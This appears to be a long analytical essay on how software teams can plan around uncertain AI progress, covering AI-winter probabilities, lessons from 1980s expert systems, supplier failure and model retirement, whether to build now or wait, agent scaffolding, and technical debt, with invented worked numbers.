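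This example uses invented numbers to relate the chances of a market crash, a winter and a slowdown. Suppose a crash has a 40% chance. A winter has a 30% chance if there is a crash and 2% if there isn't. A slowdown has a 70% chance in a winter and 20% otherwise. The chance of a winter is then about 13%, and the chance of a slowdown is about 27%. Nearly two-thirds of the slowdowns happen without a winter, so a software team that watched only for a loss of funding would miss most of them.

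### How far one warning sign should move an estimate

Suppose a winter follows 10% of periods, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those periods and 40% of the others. Out of 1,000 periods, the sign appears in 80 of the 100 that a winter follows and in 360 of the other 900. A winter therefore follows 80 of the 440 periods with the sign, or about 18%.

The sign nearly doubles the probability of a winter, but having no winter is still more than four times as likely. A common warning sign should therefore change a plan only a little. If the sign does not appear, the chance of a winter falls to 20 in 560, or just under 4%.

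Published warnings are probably weaker evidence than this invented sign, because they are common during booms. In October 2025, Fortune described stalled pilot projects, closer scrutiny of smaller startups and customers who doubted their returns, and left open whether a winter would follow. Spending then rose sharply. If articles like this appeared before 95% of winters and in 70% of other periods, reading one would raise the probability of a winter only from 10% to 13%.

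A sign justifies a large increase in the probability of a winter only if it is rare at other times. If a sign appeared before 80% of winters but in only 5% of other periods, seeing it would raise the probability from 10% to 64%.

Two signs that each double the odds of a winter would together raise its probability from 10% to 31%, but only if they were independent. Share prices and surveys of fund managers often react to the same news, so counting them separately would overstate the probability. A fall in share prices followed by a fall in chip orders is stronger evidence, because it shows a change in what companies buy as well as in what people expect.

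## What happens to software when its AI supplier fails or changes

Software often stays in use for ten years or more. In that time its AI supplier may replace the model several times, raise its prices or fail. Companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s had much the same problems with their suppliers, and some kept their software running long after the market for AI tools had collapsed. But those companies had working copies of the software, while most customers today reach a model over the internet and have no copy to keep.

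### XCON and the cost of upkeep

DEC's customers could choose from many components, and some orders contained incompatible parts while others lacked essential ones. Technical editors had to check the orders, which created a bottleneck. DEC had tried many times to automate the job before researchers at Carnegie Mellon wrote XCON.

*R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, reports that the company received a version of the expert system XCON with about 750 rules in 1980 and found that it needed ongoing maintenance. Most of the engineers who took it over were not AI specialists, and none knew the language its rules were written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later started a training programme for such engineers, with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance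 was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

XCON had about 2,500 rules when Polit wrote. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the number at 6,200 and estimated that about half changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. XCON still did its job well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language called RIME and began writing a successor in it.

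Whether all this work paid off depends on which estimate of the savings is right. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh puts them at $40 million a year but gives no source, though his count of 59 maintenance staff comes from *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989), a paper by members of DEC's own team. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the savings at $25 million a year and reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. Both estimates could be right, since the higher one also covers a related system. The often-repeated total of $40 million over six years is hard to reconcile with either.

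If each of the 59 staff cost DEC $100,000 a year, the total was $5.9 million a year. Annual savings of $40 million would be almost seven times that, and annual savings of $25 million about four times. But if the $40 million was saved over six years, that is $6.7 million a year, which would barely cover the staff. The comparison slightly understates XCON's return, because the 59 people also looked after DEC's other internal expert systems.

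### What owners did when the toolmakers failed

Most of the companies that sold expert-system tools took many years to disappear, so their customers had time to make other arrangements. Senator reports that the British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and that Inference Corporation was sold a year later. Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010. IntelliCorp converted its main tool to run on personal computers and sold its assets only in 2019.

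A product can disappear much sooner than its maker. The computer company Sperry sold Texas Instruments' Lisp machines under its own name. Sperry gave up after about three years because its sales staff could not or would not sell them, according to Feigenbaum, who sat on its board. He recalled this in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of industry veterans. Buyers depended on two companies, either of which could end the product without going bankrupt.

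Some owners moved their programs to other computers. NASA had a system for scheduling repairs to the space shuttle between flights, work that cost over $1 million a day. Its developers built it partly on Texas Instruments' Lisp machines, then converted it to run on IBM hardware. They apparently converted it again when the Kennedy Space Center changed to ordinary workstations. Peter Friedland, who described the project at the meeting, believed that the team had written its scheduling rules by hand, without a commercial expert-system tool, in which case NASA did not depend on a toolmaker. The system saved at least $2 million or so per shuttle overhaul by ending weekend overtime, which gave NASA a good reason to pay for the conversions.

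A shared standard made such moves easier. DARPA brought the makers of Lisp together to agree on a version called Common Lisp, which two rivals, Lucid and Franz, both sold. Lucid raised $15 million, while Franz took only $1.5 million from outside. Equipment makers told Franz's founder, Fritz Kunze, that people at DARPA had warned them to buy from Lucid. Lucid went bankrupt, and Franz was still selling Lisp in 2018. A customer who had chosen the better-funded supplier would have lost it, but a program that kept to the standard would have been easier to move. To meet the standard, Kunze's company had to rewrite its product almost from scratch.

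Other owners built the useful part of an expert system into a larger product. The oilfield company Schlumberger had a program called the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted the tilt of rock layers around a borehole. For a while the company charged customers 50 cents a foot for this. Reid Smith, who worked on the program, said that similar methods were still in Schlumberger's main software decades later, alongside neural networks and statistics. Expert-system technology also ended up in enterprise search and business rules, according to a Computer History Museum summary of another session.

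A few customers took over support, much as DEC had done with XCON, but many companies stopped using their systems. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up a group of commercial expert systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, while about a third were thriving. Gill found that the main reasons for the losses were that users did not accept the system, the developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. Technical and economic failure did not explain most of them. This suggests that a system could easily fall out of use while its supplier was still in business.

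Customers and suppliers could also have different experiences of the same market. The trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies, in its sixth volume, reported that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years, although most corporate computing departments remained sceptical. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers describing them had appeared since 1986. Businesses were therefore still reporting useful systems after the toolmakers' troubles had begun, but these reports are little evidence of how many systems failed, because companies tend to publish their successes.

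Some customers even gained from a supplier's failure. Schlumberger used Connection Machines, the parallel computers that had disappointed Moravec, to turn seismic recordings into maps of underground depth. Smith recalled that this business became quite profitable after the manufacturer failed, because Schlumberger could buy processors very cheaply. But leftover parts eventually run out, and the company still had to know how to operate the processors.

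### How a model can change or disappear today

Lisp machines kept working after their makers closed, but a hosted model runs on the supplier's computers and stops working for every customer when the supplier switches it off. A customer today may therefore have weeks to react to a supplier's collapse, while customers in the 1980s often had years.

Suppliers retire models much more often than they collapse. Keeping an old model available takes up chips and staff time, so suppliers withdraw it, usually after announcing a date and recommending a replacement. Suppose a supplier gives 90 days' notice, which is about 64 working days. If a product has 40 prompts (the written instructions a program sends to a model), and each takes two days to retest and adjust, the job would take one person 80 working days, so it would need two people to finish in time.

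If the supplier retires its models every 18 months, a product that lasts eight years will have to change models five times, which will take 400 working days in total. A supplier with a 3% chance of failing each year has about a 22% chance of failing in that time. Both rates are invented, but a team that prepares only for bankruptcy is probably preparing for the rarer problem.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Suppliers may offer one name that always points to the newest version and another that points to a fixed version. A team that uses the fixed version can choose when to switch, at least until the supplier retires that version. Changes around the model, such as new safety filters or usage limits, can still affect the team's software.

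Even a better model can break a product. Suppose the old model handles 900 of a team's 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 940. The new model might have fixed 70 failures and introduced 30, so customers who relied on those 30 cases will see errors they didn't see before. The effect is larger for agents because small errors add up over many steps. In a 20-step task, a fall from 99% to 97% reliability per step cuts the share of runs finished without an error from 82% to 54%.

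If a supplier raises its price, the software keeps working but may no longer make money. If a customer pays $100 a month, the model costs $15 and everything else costs $55, the company earns $30. If the price of the model triples to $45, that profit is gone. Even if better chips cut running costs by 29% a year, as in the earlier example, and the supplier passed on all the savings, the price would take more than three years to fall back to $15.

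The likelihood of such a rise depends on how far current prices are below cost. Prices about 4% higher would have covered Anthropic's recent operating loss if no customers had left, so a tripling of its average price looks unlikely. But some of its products may lose a lot of money, and other suppliers may be further from covering their costs. A team whose plan depends on a temporary discount, such as those OpenAI has offered businesses, should check whether its product would still be viable at full price.

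### A narrow interface to the model

The easiest protection is to send every request to the model through one small part of the program. That part returns each result, such as the category of a complaint, to the rest of the software in a fixed format. To change suppliers, programmers edit that one part instead of searching the whole product for code that depends on the old model.

Expert-system companies were slow to learn the value of standard programming languages. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) found that tools written in Lisp worked poorly with customers' databases and other software. Corporate computing departments often had to build the connections themselves, and people who knew Lisp were scarce and expensive. Toolmakers that used standard languages from the start, such as Neuron Data, did better than those that switched late.

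A clear boundary also lets a team improve one part without changing the others. In the Dipmeter Advisor, one part of the program turned raw measurements into features of the rock, and another applied rules to those features. Smith said nothing improved the system's performance as much as better feature extraction.

An interface takes some programming time and makes it harder to use features that only one supplier offers. It also cannot make two models behave alike. Prompts accumulate small corrections over the years, much as XCON accumulated rules, and many of them address one model's weaknesses. For example, if a model guesses too often, a team might tell it to refuse whenever it is unsure. A more cautious model given the same instruction might refuse reasonable requests. Descriptions of an agent's tools have the same problem, since one model may call a tool correctly from a short description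 while another needs examples. Switching the connection might take an afternoon, but adjusting prompts and tools can take weeks.

### Tests and records that the team owns

To find out whether a replacement works, a team needs its own test cases and an agreed way to judge each answer. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because they don't cover the team's documents, customers or rules.

The test set needs enough cases to distinguish a real change from luck. In the earlier example, the new model fixed 70 of 1,000 cases and broke 30. If two equally good models disagreed on 100 cases, they would split them at least that unevenly less than once in 10,000 comparisons. With only 100 test cases, the same rates would mean seven fixed and three broken, and two equally good models would split ten disagreements at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

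If writing and checking each case takes ten minutes, 1,000 cases take about 167 hours, or a month of one person's work. The correct answers go out of date when products and policies change, so somebody also has to maintain the tests. At XCON's rate of change, perhaps half the cases would need updating every year. Some teams save time by asking another AI model to grade the answers, but then the tests also depend on a model that its supplier can change or retire.

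Stored inputs and outputs from real use include cases the team did not think of. The team can send last month's requests to a new model and look at the answers that differ. Storage is cheap, but the records may contain personal or confidential information, which the team has to protect and perhaps delete. The stored outputs are also only the previous model's answers, which may have been wrong.

Records are less useful for testing agents. If a new agent opens a different file at step three than the old agent did, the recorded results of steps four to twenty no longer apply. The team then needs a test environment that responds to whatever the agent does, which takes much more work to build than a list of questions and answers.

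### A second supplier or an open-weight model

A second supplier protects against price rises and sudden closure, provided its model has already passed the team's tests. To keep it ready, the team has to test every important change with both suppliers' models, and it may lose a volume discount by splitting the work. The team can send the second supplier a small share of ordinary requests to find problems before an emergency.

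Two suppliers are more likely to fail together if they rent computers from the same cloud company. Suppose each is out of service 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If half of each supplier's failures come from a shared cause, both will be down at the same time for about 44 hours a year. Bankruptcies can also share a cause, since an AI winter would make it harder for all suppliers to raise money. Phillips describes this problem among the AI companies of the 1980s, many of which depended on DARPA's money for both research and sales.

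With an open-weight model, the customer has a copy of the software again, as in the days of Lisp machines. The maker cannot switch off, alter or reprice a copy the customer already has, though the licence may limit how the customer uses it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but a fallback model only has to do the product's own tasks well enough.

The main cost of keeping your own model is running it. Suppose suitable computers cost $15,000 a month and a hosted model charges one cent per request. The two options cost the same at 1.5 million requests a month. A company with 300,000 requests a month would pay $3,000 for the hosted model or $15,000 to run its own, before paying any staff. A small company can reduce the cost by storing the model and renting computers only for regular tests or in an emergency. But if a large supplier collapsed, many other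 customers would be looking for the same computers.

DEC had XCON's rules and the right to change them, yet still needed a year of outside help to maintain them. Similarly, a team can have a model's weights without knowing how to run it reliably, secure it or adapt it. A copy of a model also learns nothing new after its training ends, so a product that needs recent facts has to supply them to the model from a database or a search engine.

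Not every product needs all of this. At the copier company Ricoh, one or two people spent a year or two building a system that helped telephone staff diagnose faults, and a Chicago help desk used it for ten years. Peter Hart, who described it at the museum's meeting, considered it simple and very cost-effective. If a system is that cheap to build, replacing it after a supplier fails may cost less than paying for a fallback for years.

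### When progress stops but the supplier survives

A supplier's failure takes away something that a team already uses, while a halt in progress takes away only improvements that it was expecting.

| Event | Does the product still work? | Can the team get the same ability elsewhere? | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model retired** | Until the announced date | Usually | Tests that the team owns |
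| **Behaviour changes** | Yes, with different results | Usually | A fixed version and stored cases |
| **Price rises** | Yes, at a lower profit | Often | A tested second supplier |
| **Supplier fails** | Perhaps only for days or weeks | Yes, if its rivals survive | A second supplier or an open-weight copy |
| **Progress halts** | Yes | Yes, but nothing better | Better checking and easier maintenance |

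Being able to switch models is worth less when no model is improving. A team might still switch to save money, but it cannot expect the next model to fix its product's mistakes. The team has to reduce those mistakes itself, for example by checking answers automatically, giving the model better information or sending difficult cases to a person. DEC similarly invested in a program it already had when it decided to rewrite XCON in RIME.

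A halt could also simplify maintenance. If suppliers released new models less often, they would have less reason to retire old ones, and a team's prompts and tests would stay valid for longer. Rapid progress has the opposite effect, so a team may spend the most on replacing models when the AI industry is doing well.

In an AI winter, some suppliers could fail while the remaining suppliers' models improved slowly. A copy of an open-weight model would keep the product running, but features the team had promised because it expected a better model would still not work.

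## Whether to build now, wait for better models, or build in stages

If AI models keep improving, a team can sometimes save work by starting a project later. If they don't, the team loses the time it spent waiting and still has most of the work to do. A team can also build in stages, starting with part of the product and deciding on the rest after seeing how fast models are improving.

### When waiting gets a job done sooner

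*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when a researcher should put off a long calculation and buy a faster computer later. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the researcher buys one computer at the start and keeps it until the calculation ends.

Suppose the work would take *T* years at today's speed, and speed doubles every *d* years. A researcher who waits *t* years finishes after

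*t* + *T* × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

years. The first term is the wait and the second is the calculation itself, which gets shorter as computers get faster. Each extra month of waiting costs a month but saves less than the one before, because there is less calculation left to shorten. Waiting therefore pays only if *T* is greater than *d*/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. The best wait is then

*d* × log₂(*T* × ln 2 / *d*)

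If computing speed doubles every 18 months, waiting for faster machines saves time only on calculations that would take more than 26 months on today's machines. A researcher whose calculation would take 41 months should wait a year before starting, and will finish about three months earlier than by starting at once.

The same formula applies to a software project that would take four years at today's speed. If speed doubles every year, the team should wait about 1.5 years and will finish 2.9 years from now. If speed doubles every four years, waiting saves time only on projects that would take more than 5.8 years at today's speed, so the team should start now.

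Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) made a similar "wait calculation" for journeys to the stars, where a faster ship that leaves later might overtake one that leaves today. According to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), Kennedy found that the best way to reach Barnard's Star, about six light years away, was to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145.

Whether to wait depends heavily on the growth rate. Kennedy assumed that speeds double about once a century, in which case travelers who wait will arrive sooner on any journey longer than about 144 years. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that speed records since an 1804 steam locomotive had doubled every 15 years, which lowers the threshold to about 22 years.

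A team that overestimates how fast tools will improve can lose more time by waiting than it hoped to save. In the four-year project, a team that expects speed to double every year and waits 1.5 years will finish 13 months early if it is right. It will finish about seven months late if speed doubles only every four years, and a year and a half late if tools stop improving altogether. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the arithmetic for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Kennedy, in a paragraph that Centauri Dreams quotes, also thought it wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough that would beat the known growth rate.

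### Why the formula overstates the case for waiting

Unlike the researcher with one computer, a software team can usually switch to a better AI coding tool mid-project. If switching takes no time, the team should always start at once, because its speed will still rise as the tools improve. If the work would take four years at today's speed, and that speed doubles every year, the team would finish in about 1.9 years, a year earlier than if it waited.

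Better models also speed up only part of a project. Suppose the team spends two of the four years programming and the other two agreeing requirements, getting access to data and training users, which better models don't shorten. Even if the team can't change tools midway, the best wait is less than six months and saves only about one month instead of 13. If the team can do the non-programming work first, it doesn't need to wait at all, because after two years the programming would take six months and the project would end after two and a half years.

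It is also easy to use the wrong doubling time. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, but it measures the length of task an agent can complete, not how fast a team finishes projects. With *d* at 3.6 months, the formula would recommend delaying every project that would take more than about five months.

The formula also accounts only for the finishing date. Software earns money or saves work once it is in use, so a team deciding whether to wait has to count what it would give up in the meantime.

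### A three-year project under fast, middling and slow progress

Suppose a product will be useful for three years from today, costs $1 million to build in full now, and brings in $600,000 a year. Over three years it brings in $1.8 million, so the net gain is $800,000 whatever happens to AI.

If the team waits a year, the product brings in only 12, but better models may make it cheaper to build. It costs 3 if progress is fast, 6 if it is moderate and 9 if it is slow, which leaves a net gain of 9, 6 or 3.

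The team could also build a simpler first stage now for 3. This stage brings in 3 a year for three years, a net gain of 6. A year later, the team can add the rest, which brings in another 3 a year for two years. This second stage would cost 7 today, but after a year it costs 2.1, 4.2 or 6.3, depending on the pace of progress. Under slow progress, the team would pay 6.3 to bring in 6, so it stops after the first stage.

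| Plan | Fast progress | Middling progress | Slow progress | Average with odds of 50/30/20 | Average with odds of 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build everything now** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Wait a year** | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| **Build in stages** | 9.9 | 7.8 | 6 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

With a 50% chance of fast progress and a 20% chance of slow progress, building in stages has the highest average result. If those two chances are swapped, building everything now is the better choice. The chance of a slowdown is hard to estimate, so it helps to know where the decision changes. If the chance of middling progress stays at 30%, building in stages is best when the chance of fast progress is above about 37%.

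Waiting is never the best plan in this example, even under fast progress, because the first stage earns money from the first year. If the team could not build the product in stages, fast progress would have to be more than two-thirds likely for waiting to beat building now, even with no risk of slow progress.

A team that must avoid a bad result might also choose differently from one that looks only at averages. Building now guarantees 8 here, while staging could bring as little as 6 and waiting as little as 3. But this guarantee assumes the team knows what the product will earn.

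### What option value means in this example

The second stage is an option, because the team may build it but doesn't have to. Option value is the value to the team of being able to decide later, when it knows more. The team can measure this by comparing the staged plan with a plan that commits it today to building both stages.

With odds of 50/30/20, the committed plan averages 8.43 and the flexible one 8.49. The right to refuse the second stage is therefore worth only 0.06, because it saves 0.3 in the 20% of cases where progress is slow. Most of the benefit of staging comes from buying the second stage later at a lower price.

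A team has more reason to build in stages if it is unsure what users want as well as how fast AI will improve, because the right to refuse is then worth much more. Suppose the second part of the product has a one-in-three chance of being useless, and the team will know after a year of using the first part. Building everything now then averages 5 instead of 8. The staged plan falls only to 7.7, and about 1.2 of that comes from the right to refuse. With the pessimistic odds of 20/30/50, staging now has the higher average too, at 6.9 compared with 5.

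Greater uncertainty can make an option more valuable even when the average forecast stays the same. Suppose a second stage would bring in 6. If it is certain to cost 6, the option to build it is worth nothing. If it is equally likely to cost 3 or 9, the average cost is still 6, but the team gains 3 by building in the first case and loses nothing by declining in the second, so the option is worth 1.5.

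Researchers have applied this reasoning to software since the 1990s. In *Software Design*, Sullivan proposed treating design as a series of irreversible investments of uncertain value. Dividing a program into independent parts, or modules, creates many small options, because a team can later replace one part without rebuilding the others.

According to *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002), the option to replace a part later is worth more if the replacement might be much better than the current part, and if trying alternatives is cheap. It is worth less if other parts depend on that part's details. The team then has to subtract the cost of dividing the program up.

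An AI model is a good candidate to be a replaceable part by the first test, at least while progress is fast. It does less well on the third test if prompts and tool descriptions throughout the product depend on how one model behaves.

*The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, 2001) tests the theory on a small indexing program that the computer scientist David Parnas had used to compare two ways of dividing up a program. Its calculation favours the same design Parnas did. This shows that the theory can reproduce an expert's judgement on a textbook case, but not that it can predict which commercial projects will be profitable.

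Some of the mathematics also comes from financial markets, which it suits better than software. *Why Real Options Is the Wrong Approach to Software Valuation* (Amram, 2004) rejects valuing software this way. *Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026) does use options to study software, but accepts that formulas based on market prices don't apply to the risk that a particular product idea will fail, because nobody trades that risk. A table of scenarios and odds avoids this problem, but its results depend on how accurate the odds are.

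### How much of a later improvement an existing system can use

The three-year example assumes that a product built now gains nothing when models improve, but a team may be able to put a better model into the finished product. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a pilot or wait.

Full deployment earns money at once, but the installed system gains only a fraction *ρ* of any later improvement in AI unless the company pays for another rebuild. A pilot earns no money, but it gives the company skills it can use later. A company that runs a pilot or waits sees how far AI has advanced before deciding whether to deploy.

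In Tewari's numerical example, AI is at level 1 today and is expected to reach 1.8 in the next period. If *ρ* is 0.2, full deployment is worth −0.10, waiting is worth 0.01 and a pilot is worth 0.12. If *ρ* is 0.8, full deployment is worth 0.36 and becomes the best choice. By Tewari's formula, full deployment and a pilot are equally good when *ρ* is about 0.48.

If the expected level rises to 2.4, the break-even value of *ρ* rises to about 0.73. Faster expected progress makes AI more valuable but can also strengthen the case for delaying full deployment, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox." If the expected level is only 1.4, the pilot loses money and waiting is worth nothing, but deployment with *ρ* at 0.8 still has a small positive value. A company that expects a slowdown therefore has more reason to deploy a useful system now.

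These numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real companies, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software. The model also assumes that modularity has no drawbacks, although it can make a system slower or more complicated. Tewari's pilot earns nothing, so it is less attractive than the first stage in the three-year example, which pays for itself.

Tewari considers a pilot worthwhile only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, and that condition is still useful. A company that builds a polished demonstration around one model's current interface may learn little that it can use with the next model. A pilot that establishes where the data are, how to judge an answer and which cases need a person will still be useful after the model changes.

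### Scaffolding that better models made unnecessary

Teams most often have to choose between building now and waiting when they plan scaffolding, because the next model may be able to do the same job without it. Researchers often call the scaffolding around an agent its "harness".

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a piece of scaffolding that became useless within months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, tended to finish long tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Developers worked around this by clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. When they used the same scaffolding with Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, the problem was gone and the resets were no longer needed.

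The next model made another piece unnecessary. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which one agent planned an application, a second built it and a third tested it. The builder worked on one feature at a time when it used Opus 4.5. The engineer stopped dividing the work this way with Opus 4.6, and the builder still ran coherently for more than two hours.

The planner and the tester remained in use. Without the planner, the builder started work too soon and produced an application with fewer features. The tester still found serious gaps in a music program, including a recording button that didn't record anything, but the tester was no longer worth using on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone. This evidence comes from one engineer at a company that sells the models, who judged a few applications mostly by using them.

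Benchmark results support the same pattern more broadly. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares elaborate harnesses with a minimal one, mini-SWE-agent, on real software bugs. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the OpenHands harness had a solve rate 13.6 percentage points higher than the minimal one. With Claude 4 Sonnet, released three months later, the advantage was 5.5 points. The advantage of another harness, SWE-agent, fell from 9.6 points to 4.1.

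Part of this fall could come from the benchmark, because a stronger model leaves fewer failures for a harness to fix. As a share of the minimal harness's failures, OpenHands' advantage still fell from 29% to 16%, so most of the decline remains. But a third harness, listed as "Tools", removed 22% of those failures with the older model and 21% with the newer one. Its advantage in points shrank only because there were fewer failures left.

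By late 2026, elaborate harnesses had little average advantage on several coding benchmarks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses across seven models and found average differences of no more than 1.5 points on a set of hard tasks, too small to distinguish from chance. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 scored higher with its maker's own harness than with mini-SWE-agent.

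A harness can still change how much an agent costs to run. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task. But the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another. A team might therefore keep scaffolding that no longer improves results if it halves the token bill.

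### Scaffolding that stayed useful

Other tests from 2026 found large differences between harnesses even with strong models. In *OS-Bench* (2026), agents had to move software from one operating system to another. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 11% of the Linux tasks with SWE-agent and 23% with OpenHands. No harness was best for every model, so a team that switches models can't assume its current harness will suit the new one.

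*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) directly tested whether stronger models depend less on scaffolding. Starace predicted before collecting any data that they would. Five models then answered questions that required web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from a structured approach, and its score changed by up to 28 points depending on the scaffolding.

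Starace's result is a good reason to doubt any simple rule, but the 28 points may exaggerate the effect. That figure leaves out runs affected by a bug, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffolding also had a different web tool, and Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, which most users would want on for such questions.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that procedures written by developers still made a difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, though an earlier study by the same researchers had found that a better model often helped more than a better agent design. Benchmarks may disagree because scaffolding does several jobs. Instructions on how to approach ordinary programming may add little once a model does it well, but scaffolding that provides information or tools the model would otherwise lack can remain useful however capable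 the model becomes.

Some scaffolding becomes more useful with a better model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a test in which models searched the web for hard-to-find facts and could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how much summarising it was allowed to do. In the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%, because the newer models were better at choosing what to remember.

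Scaffolding also serves purposes unrelated to a model's weaknesses. A company may want a log of every action an agent takes, a screen where customers can choose between options, or a person's approval before the agent makes a payment. Better models can change how a team builds these features, but the company will still need them.

### When a piece of scaffolding is worth building

Suppose a piece of scaffolding takes 30 working days to build and saves 10 days of checking a month. A new model is due in two months and has an 80% chance of making the scaffolding unnecessary. Otherwise the scaffolding stays useful for two years from today.

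If the team builds now, it loses 10 days in the first case and gains 210 in the second, an average gain of 34 days. If it waits for the new model and builds only if necessary, its average gain is 38 days. If the new model is six months away instead, building now gains an average of 66 days and waiting gains 30.

In general, building now is better if

savings before the next model > cost of building × chance that the model makes it unnecessary

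Here the right side is 30 × 0.8, or 24 days, and the scaffolding saves that much time in 2.4 months. If progress slows, the next model arrives later or is less likely to solve the problem, and either change favours building now.

The rule also assumes that the team removes scaffolding once it stops helping, but it can be hard to tell which parts have stopped helping. Anthropic's engineer first tried to cut the three-agent system back drastically, but the results got worse and it was difficult to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Whenever a team changes models, it can run its own tests with and without each part to find out which ones it no longer needs, and put back any part whose removal makes the results worse.

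Clear boundaries between parts make such changes easier. Anthropic redesigned its service for running agents to separate the harness, the record of events and the environment in which an agent runs code, so engineers can replace any one of them without disturbing the others. The redesign also cut the typical wait for an agent's first response by about 60%, because sessions no longer had to set up an environment they might not need. Modularity can therefore be worth the effort even if models stop improving.

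### Building for the next model

Some developers go further and design products for models that don't exist yet. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, says in a transcript on Versolexis, "We build for the model six months from now." He advises founders to look for tasks that models do badly today, because later models will do them well. Engineers at the financial-software company Ramp also refuse to build for today's models, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with the company.

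The advice makes sense when progress is fast. A team that designs only for today's model may spend months on scaffolding that the next model makes unnecessary, and may finish just as a competitor releases a simpler product that does more. Claude Code became very successful, but according to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, it was a poor fit for its market in its first months because the models were not yet good enough.

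Anthropic could wait through those months because it had other income and was developing the models that Claude Code needed, so it knew more than outsiders about what was coming. Most software companies have neither advantage. Successful founders are also more likely to be asked for advice than founders who ran out of money while waiting for a better model.

Suppose a new product will work only when agents can handle tasks four times as long as they can now, which requires two doublings of the time horizon. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the wait would be about seven months. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the wait would be 14 months. If investment halved and the doubling time rose to 26 months, as in the first year of the earlier example, the wait would be more than four years at that rate. A company with enough money for one year would run out before the product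 worked in the second and third cases.

Building ahead also means rebuilding often. Cherny says that no part of Claude Code was around six months earlier. A team can keep this up while each rewrite makes the product noticeably better, but if models improve slowly, it spends effort on rewrites that achieve little.

A team can build ahead with less risk by making the first stage useful with today's model and leaving the features that need a better model for the second stage. For example, a team that eventually wants an agent to settle insurance claims could start with one that collects the documents and drafts a decision for a person to check. If a later model passes the team's tests, the team can let it settle simple claims alone. If no such model arrives, customers still have a product that saves them work, and the team has spent little on automatic settlement.

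## Technical debt, staffing and roadmaps when the pace of AI is unknown

Building in stages lets a team put off some decisions, but it has to make others before it knows how fast AI will improve, even though their effects last for years. A shortcut in the code can slow every later change, and a team that stops training junior developers may not notice the loss until its senior ones leave.

### The argument for taking on more debt

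Technical debt is future work that a team creates by taking a shortcut now. That work can grow the longer the team puts it off, as a loan accrues interest. If other code comes to depend on a badly designed database, replacing the database gets harder every month. But a clumsy piece of code that nothing else uses takes about as much work to fix in three years as it does today.

Duffield (2026) argues in *Negative-interest tech debt* that AI could make the interest rate on technical debt negative. If models improve enough in a year, a bad database will be easier to replace then than now, even though more code will depend on it. Teams that expect this should spend less time on repairs and more on new features. Duffield calls this a gamble, because AI may not improve fast enough to fix the problems they put off.

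Suppose replacing the database takes 100 working days today. Over the next year, new code adds 50 days to that work, and the team loses two days a month to the bad design. The table compares the total working days spent if the team waits a year with the total for an isolated flaw that also takes 100 days to fix today.

| Effort that better tools save after a year | Database that other code depends on | Isolated flaw |
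|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 99 | 50 |
| **25%** | 137 | 75 |
| **5%** | 167 | 95 |

If the team postpones the database fix, tools have to halve the effort within a year for the team to break even. Postponing the isolated fix saves work at any pace of progress. A team unsure how fast AI will improve can therefore safely postpone fixing isolated flaws, but should fix flaws that other code is starting to depend on.

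Postponing a repair also frees 100 days for new features, which may earn money sooner. But a reply to Duffield, *tech debt is weird*, argues that AI makes features less valuable as fast as it makes debt easier to repay. On this view, postponing a repair makes sense only if the team gains a real advantage by releasing a feature first, so a feature that competitors can copy in a week wouldn't justify keeping a bad database for years.

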